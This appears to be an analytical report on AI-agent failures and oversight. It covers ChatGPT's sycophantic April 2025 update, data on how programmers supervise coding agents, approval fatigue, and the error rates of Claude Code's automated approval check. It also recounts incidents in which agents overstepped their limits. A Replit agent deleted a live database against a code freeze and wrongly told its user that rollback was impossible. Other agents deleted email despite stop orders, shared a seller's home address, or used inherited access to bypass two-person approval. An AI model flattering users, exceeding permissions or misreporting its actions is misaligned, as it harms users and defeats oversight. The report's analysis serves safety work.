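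Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts. Others criticised the company's motives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* goes further, saying managers overrode the warning because they prioritised engagement. OpenAI says it watches return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful. The evidence is strong that the company put the test and trial results ahead of the experts' judgment, and OpenAI agrees that it did. It is harder to establish whether managers wanted engagement for its own sake or took it as a sign of quality.

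OpenAI's decision had some merit, because expert testers presumably have doubts about many versions that turn out to be fine, and a company that held back every one of them would release very little. However, the good results were hardly evidence against the doubts about this update, because none of the tests measured what the experts were worried about. OpenAI could have delayed the update while someone wrote a few hundred messages containing bad plans and false beliefs and compared the new model's replies with the old model's. That would have taken little work and would probably have shown whether the experts were right.

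### How users found the fault

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, praised its improved intelligence and personality. The Decoder reported at the time that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery.

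Over the weekend, users posted examples. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Other examples were more worrying. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had backed a decision to stop taking a medicine.

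Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but OpenAI had expanded the update from a small trial to all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week, in two days.

The rollback also reduced the sycophancy without removing it. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

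Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of what happened that spring and summer. A crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, but these cases are a reason to worry about the versions that stayed in use as well as the one OpenAI withdrew.

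### Personal advice

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Users had widened ChatGPT's tasks themselves, without OpenAI giving it a new permission or announcing a new purpose, and some relied heavily on what it told them.

This changed how much harm the same fault could do. Undeserved praise for a joke about a café is harmless, but it may be dangerous for someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine. Tests suited to questions about facts and code may not cover this danger.

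OpenAI had some warning of this too. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, a companion app called Replika used one of OpenAI's models, and many of the app's users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these outcomes. But the studies show that some OpenAI researchers were taking emotional use seriously months before the April update.

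### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user trial looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early, and explain its updates better.

OpenAI added a sycophancy test within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, describes two measurements. In the first, done offline, OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could draw out a bad reply, then scored the replies for sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). The second used a random sample of replies from early user trials. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o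 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April trial had no measurement of this kind, based on what the model wrote rather than on whether users liked it.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery those graders detect but kept subtler forms. That would be a milder version of the mistake of training a model on thumbs-ups and then using thumbs-ups to evaluate it.

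OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide, and in October 2025 the company added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such conversations are too rare for a small trial to measure well, so the company also uses deliberately difficult test cases. More recent tests simulate long conversations in which the user reacts to the model's replies, which can reveal faults that a single reply would not.

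The release notes have improved as well. In August 2024 OpenAI began the notes for one update with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it found it hard to describe how the replies had changed. By March 2026 the notes covered changes as small as fewer teasing phrases at the end of an answer. The notes up to May 2026 mention no alpha phase, but they record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week. Automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, so OpenAI could act without waiting for users to complain.

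The promise to let bad behaviour block a launch is harder to assess, because outsiders seldom hear about a model that OpenAI held back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report for new default models, describes a test of simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the safety policy in 90.1% of its replies, a statistically significant decline from the previous default model's 96.7%. OpenAI released the model anyway because a live trial had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. It had made the same commitment in May, in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

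As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a reassuring trial more weight than a warning. The evidence was better this time because OpenAI checked for harmful replies as well as what users liked, and deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so finding no increase in a live trial is weak reassurance.

Neither report has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers cannot track the scores from GPT-5 onwards.

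### Whether it happened again

Nothing as blatant as the April 2025 update seems to have happened since, but the pressure to please users continued. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many users found the new model cold. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that just over 24 hours later, OpenAI announced it would bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and that it then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

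Outside researchers have found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

Milder sycophancy is still easy to find. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It agreed in part. When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". One pair of questions proves little, and the evidence may favour the second claim. But the method is sound, because a model that agrees with both sides of enough such pairs must be adjusting its answers to the user's view.

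On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae reports that on all six of OpenAI's measures, the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a mental health test from 51.73 to 48.68. Because the update also shortened answers, these losses may have little to do with the change in tone. OpenAI published no comparative figures for flattery, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update removed.

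## How programmers hand over approval to a coding agent

A programmer usually has to change a setting to give a coding agent more freedom, whereas ChatGPT's users came to rely on it for personal advice without anyone changing one. The coding agent's developer can therefore count how often programmers do this. Anthropic published such counts for its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026.

A programmer might ask Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the programmer interrupts it. At the time of the study, it by default showed an approval prompt before each edit or command. Users could give standing permission for some kinds of action or turn on full auto-approval.

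### What Anthropic could measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent worked, when users interrupted it and how their habits changed with experience. But this is one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software. Programmers can run code and compare versions before releasing it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch than in law or medicine.

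The second source is Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build agents on Claude. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as searching a database or sending a message) from thousands of customers. The sample covers many more kinds of work than the first source, although software still made up nearly half of it. The researchers could not group the calls into sessions, so ten calls might belong to one long task or to ten short ones. They also could not see whether a person reviewed the work later. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests.

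To protect privacy, the researchers did not read users' data. Instead, Claude judged how complex or risky an action was and whether a person was involved, and the researchers checked its judgements against internal data where they could. The timings in Claude Code did not depend on Claude's judgements.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic timed each *turn*, the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable, so this growth came from a tiny share of turns. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number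 of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

These curves may exaggerate how much individuals changed. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching 750 sessions by mid-February would have required about five a day. People that keen may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that new users started with manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

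On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so agents get less step-by-step supervision on complex tasks, where they have more chances to go wrong.

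Only 0.8% of the calls seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls in a task would make 0.8 irreversible ones on average.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a *deployment overhang*, meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were gradually using abilities the models already had. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Third, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of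 tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

The last comparison is the weakest, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent can do a five-hour job in 40 minutes, the two figures may describe the same amount of work, in which case there is no gap to explain. Also, few people would want to leave a model that fails half the time alone with something important.

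How long a coding agent runs is a poor measure of its autonomy, because it can run for hours without being trusted with hours of decisions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data recorded by its customers' copies of Claude Code in spring 2026, found a median run of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. It also examined a few of the longest runs. In one, the agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and in another, the agent did nothing except check something every ten minutes.

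Jellyfish's data also complicate the claim about smooth growth. With Claude Opus 4.6, the longest turns stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. After Opus 4.7 came out, they rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90. Perhaps users tried the new model on longer jobs and then went back to their old habits. That would be consistent with an overhang, but a few weeks of data are not enough to tell.

Even if people could get more work out of these models, giving them more latitude might not be safe. Programmers choose which jobs to leave unattended, presumably the ones they expect to go well, so success on those jobs is weak evidence about the others. The smaller number of interventions at Anthropic is also weak evidence, because its staff know the tool unusually well and may have learned which tasks suit it.

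An agent can also do damage while completing its task, so a rising success rate does not show that harm is becoming less common. By the rule of three, 1,000 long runs without a destructive mistake are still compatible with a rate as high as one in 333. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach. A programmer can redo an afternoon's work lost from a copy of some code, but a company may not recover from losing its customer records.

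*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that users of OpenAI's Codex were handing over larger tasks. In December 2025, 35.4% of active individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share sending at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period. A model estimated these durations from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

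A programmer can give an agent a day's work and still inspect every command, so a larger task does not necessarily mean less checking. Inspecting every command is harder when several agents run at once. Johnston and colleagues found that about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time during a week in June 2026. Inside OpenAI, nearly 29% of users ran five or more at once at some point that week.

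### Better supervision or less of it

Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks this is because they have changed how they supervise. New users can refuse each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users could be safer than someone who approves 200 prompts one at a time, because they pay attention to the direction of the work.

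A more worrying interpretation is that many experienced users have stopped watching the agent. They interrupt it in 9% of turns. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent, about 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one, compared with 19% for new users. But interruptions may be concentrated among people who still watch closely, while others turn on auto-approval and leave the agent unattended. The average rates of auto-approval and interruption could then rise together, even though different sessions account for each increase.

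In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found it slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes an example of a useful interruption. A user asked the agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a project, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

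Claude Code also stops on its own, whether or not anyone is watching. It paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are helpful, but about a third were to offer a choice of approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation for an action. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may also continue without asking.

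Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the case for better supervision. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Success backed by evidence such as passing tests occurred in 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. So the people who handed over more work per instruction also got better results. But the study measured expertise in the task, which someone can have on their first day with Claude Code. Claude also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected it, so supervising well helped some people count as experts.

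An independent survey helps explain how both readings can be partly true. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Most (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened to stop a risky or destructive command.

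The developers were less careful about actions than about code. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

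Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many prompts they approved. The participants came from social media and a paid survey panel and described their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

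Watching a coding agent and interrupting it seems a reasonable way to supervise code quality, because a programmer can correct the code before anyone uses it. It works less well for actions that cause immediate harm. A command can delete a folder or send a password to an outside server in under a second, and a careful reading of the finished code may not show that either happened.

### Approval fatigue

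Approval prompts are supposed to catch such actions before they happen, but people who have to answer many requests gradually stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly might approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so users would probably reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

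Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

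The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for a programmer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline within sessions is the strongest sign of fatigue, since the stakes were the same throughout, though some of the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

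Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt told the user too little to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt may ask to run a setup script without showing what the script will do, and even a well-rested programmer would have to open the script to find out.

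The cautious default had led many users to remove permission checks altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing permissions, most of them so broad that they allowed practically any command. Removing checks is tempting when checkers catch so little. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shoe shop would have reason to check only refunds above about $1,470.

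### The automated approval mode

Anthropic was also worried about incidents involving its own agents, which it records in an internal log. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness in each case, meaning that the agent was trying to help but did something the user had not intended.

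Such cases are hard to judge from the instruction alone. If someone asks an agent to "clean up old branches", they might mean only the copies on their own computer, or also the copies that colleagues use, and the agent has to decide which.

Users could already run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. But they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and it no longer isolated the agent properly once a task needed network access. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) announced another option, an automated check that replaces the person at the approval prompt. The check allows most actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions again.

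Anthropic published the error rates of this check at launch.

| Test set | Number of actions | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions from staff use | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

The 17% figure matters most and is the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be better or worse at catching.

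Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and 20 of them overreach. The automated check would block about 40 harmless actions and let three or four of the 20 through. A programmer who has switched off all prompts would let all 20 through, so the new mode would be a large improvement for her. A colleague who reads every prompt carefully and catches 19 would save time by switching to the new mode, but two or three more overreaching actions would get through. In March, Anthropic similarly recommended the mode to people who were already skipping permissions, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the extra safety is worth. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and said it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

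Five months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By then the company was comparing the check mainly with the typical user, and it looks much better by that standard. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It let through only six that the testers had refused, while the testers approved 800 that it blocked.

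Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in the automated mode. The lower rate in the automated mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. The percentages also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the automated mode produced three times as many flagged sessions per user, it would also have produced more sessions with these harmful actions per user.

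The benefits are also plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic says that business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, but teams that adopt new tools early may already have been more productive.

Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in the automated mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather find a practical way to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Many developers seem to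 agree with him. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses mentioned agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

*Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, now recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, the automated mode for long tasks, and running without checks only in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in the automated mode, except that sessions under a special configuration for American health data still started in manual mode.

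In October Anthropic announced that the automated mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams. The company says it used results from Claude Code to strengthen the mode in all its products. But the error rates it published in March and August come from coding, where users can often test the work and restore an earlier version. Those rates may not hold for an agent that handles someone's email.

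## Three agents that did more than their users meant to allow

Claude Code's automated mode checks an action before it happens. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, users believed that an agent would avoid certain actions or ask first, but nothing in the software made it do so. The agents belonged to Replit, the OpenClaw project and Meta.

### Replit and the live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. By SaaStr's account, he had spent more than 100 hours on the app over nine days and had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. He repeated this instruction eleven times in capital letters.

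At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and the published product, so an agent that could edit test records could also delete real ones. Lemkin had thought his experiments were separate from his live data. He had also thought the freeze would hold, but Replit had no setting that enforced one, so it existed only in his messages to the agent.

After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company records. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

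Lemkin recovered his data, though accounts differ on how. He later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's statement, he might have lost data that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

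Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend, at first as a test feature. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and worked on a mode for discussing plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode was a real code freeze.

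Separating the databases was the most important change because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only view a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so this protection again depends on a person reading a prompt carefully.

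Older apps took longer to fix. Under the previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to sort her email. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she connected it to her real one and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

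Yue thought she had given the agent permission only to make suggestions. But its access to the account also let it delete mail, and the software evidently did not require her approval before a deletion.

The agent started deleting. Willison's blog describes a screenshot in which Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

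TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes the deletions as irreversible, but the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* refers only to an agent that "tried to delete" emails, so the size of the loss is a little uncertain.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model works from the text in its *context window*, which has a maximum length and holds the user's instructions, the emails the agent reads and the results of its commands. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model no longer has that instruction and continues with whatever description of the task remains.

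Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each email takes up 1,000. A test inbox of 50 emails fits easily, so compaction never happens. Reading 5,000 emails would fill the window about 25 times. If each compaction has a 98% chance of preserving the instruction, the chance that it survives all 25 is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60.

The agent would lose the instruction about 40% of the time on the large inbox, but it could sort the small one every day for a year without showing the fault. Yue's real inbox was outside the tested limits only because it was bigger.

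Her explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were new messages. Perhaps the software held them back until the agent finished what it was doing. As another precaution, Yue had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

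The software could keep a copy of important instructions and reinsert them after each compaction. That would stop the agent from losing them, but not from disregarding them. If Yue had given the agent access to read her email but not delete it, her email would have been safe in either case.

### Muse and the "Always" button

Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 22 September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. One was for a keyboard, priced at CA$15 in the screenshots described by NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Robb entered his home address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to message interested buyers, he chose "Allow Always" instead of allowing it once.

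Robb expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave anyone his address. But the permission let Muse keep sending messages based on a template that included his address, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

A man named Usman asked about the keyboard, agreed on a price and received the address. According to the Guardian's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), he arrived at 9:15 that evening with his wife and daughter. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply saying "Yep I'm here!", although Robb did not know about the visit. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent Usman an apology in Robb's name, then told Robb what had happened.

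The two men made up, and Usman later bought something else from Robb. But a stranger had learned Robb's address, which could not be undone, and Robb pointed out that the visit could have been much worse for someone more vulnerable. Usman had thought he was writing to Robb, and he lost an evening because of a permission someone else had given.

Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls. According to Mint, Meta also said it would make the permission prompt clearer. David Singleton of Meta added that in similar reports the company had investigated, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission properly. Robb disputes that this happened in his case. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta did admit a separate mistake, in which Muse had suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another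 item.

Meta has a point about the messages, since Robb did press the button. But if a professional technology reviewer misunderstood the prompt, many other users probably would too. His permission to send messages ended up covering a sale, a meeting and his address. Meta has promised to reword the prompt, which suggests the company saw the problem.

Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it had stopped. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

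When Muse reached Britain in November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) promised that "Each yes covers only what you approved". Users must approve every purchase, but for other tasks they can still give a standing permission and choose how long it lasts. A separate security agent compares Muse's actions, and the information it sends out, with the permissions the user has granted. This may well catch an agent that exceeds its permissions, but it might have let Robb's address through, because Meta found that Muse had stayed within its permissions in that case.

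Muse's access to other apps has surprised other users. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Meta called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

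### Instructions and enforced limits

A technical limit can stop an agent from doing something even when an instruction fails to. Suppose the shoe shop's manager wants no refunds above $200. She can write this in the assistant's instructions, but then the assistant has to remember the instruction, interpret it as she meant it and follow it. She can also set the payment account to reject larger refunds, which works even if the assistant does none of these things.

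Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction it still had, and OpenClaw's agent probably no longer had its instruction. Robb had given Muse no instruction about offers because he assumed it would ask. A technical limit could have prevented the harm in all three cases. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others".

Instructions are still useful because they can express requests that no setting can, such as refunding only fair complaints. Limits also block some useful work. For example, Replit's agent can no longer repair a mistake in live data, even when the user wants it to. It makes sense to use instructions for how to do a task and save limits for actions that would be hard to undo.

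An enforced limit can also fail if the agent has a permission granted for another purpose. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and could bypass this rule. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards.

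### Later deletions

The closest later parallel to Lemkin's case is the deletion of a database at a company called PocketOS in 2026. Wang and colleagues report that an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was doing a routine task in *staging*, an environment where programmers test changes before they go live. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, issued for managing web domains. The token also gave permission to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

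As at Replit, the user did not realise that an agent doing development work could delete live data. But PocketOS already had a separate environment for trying out changes, much like the separation Replit had introduced the year before, and the token worked in both the test and live environments. The PocketOS backups disappeared along with the database, whereas Lemkin could still use the rollback. Yue had at least three minutes to object, although this did her little good, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to respond.

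In another case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files on a personal computer. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. These publicised cases are too few to show whether such deletions are becoming more common or more serious, but they do show that Replit's fix protected only its own customers.

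### How common each kind of failure is

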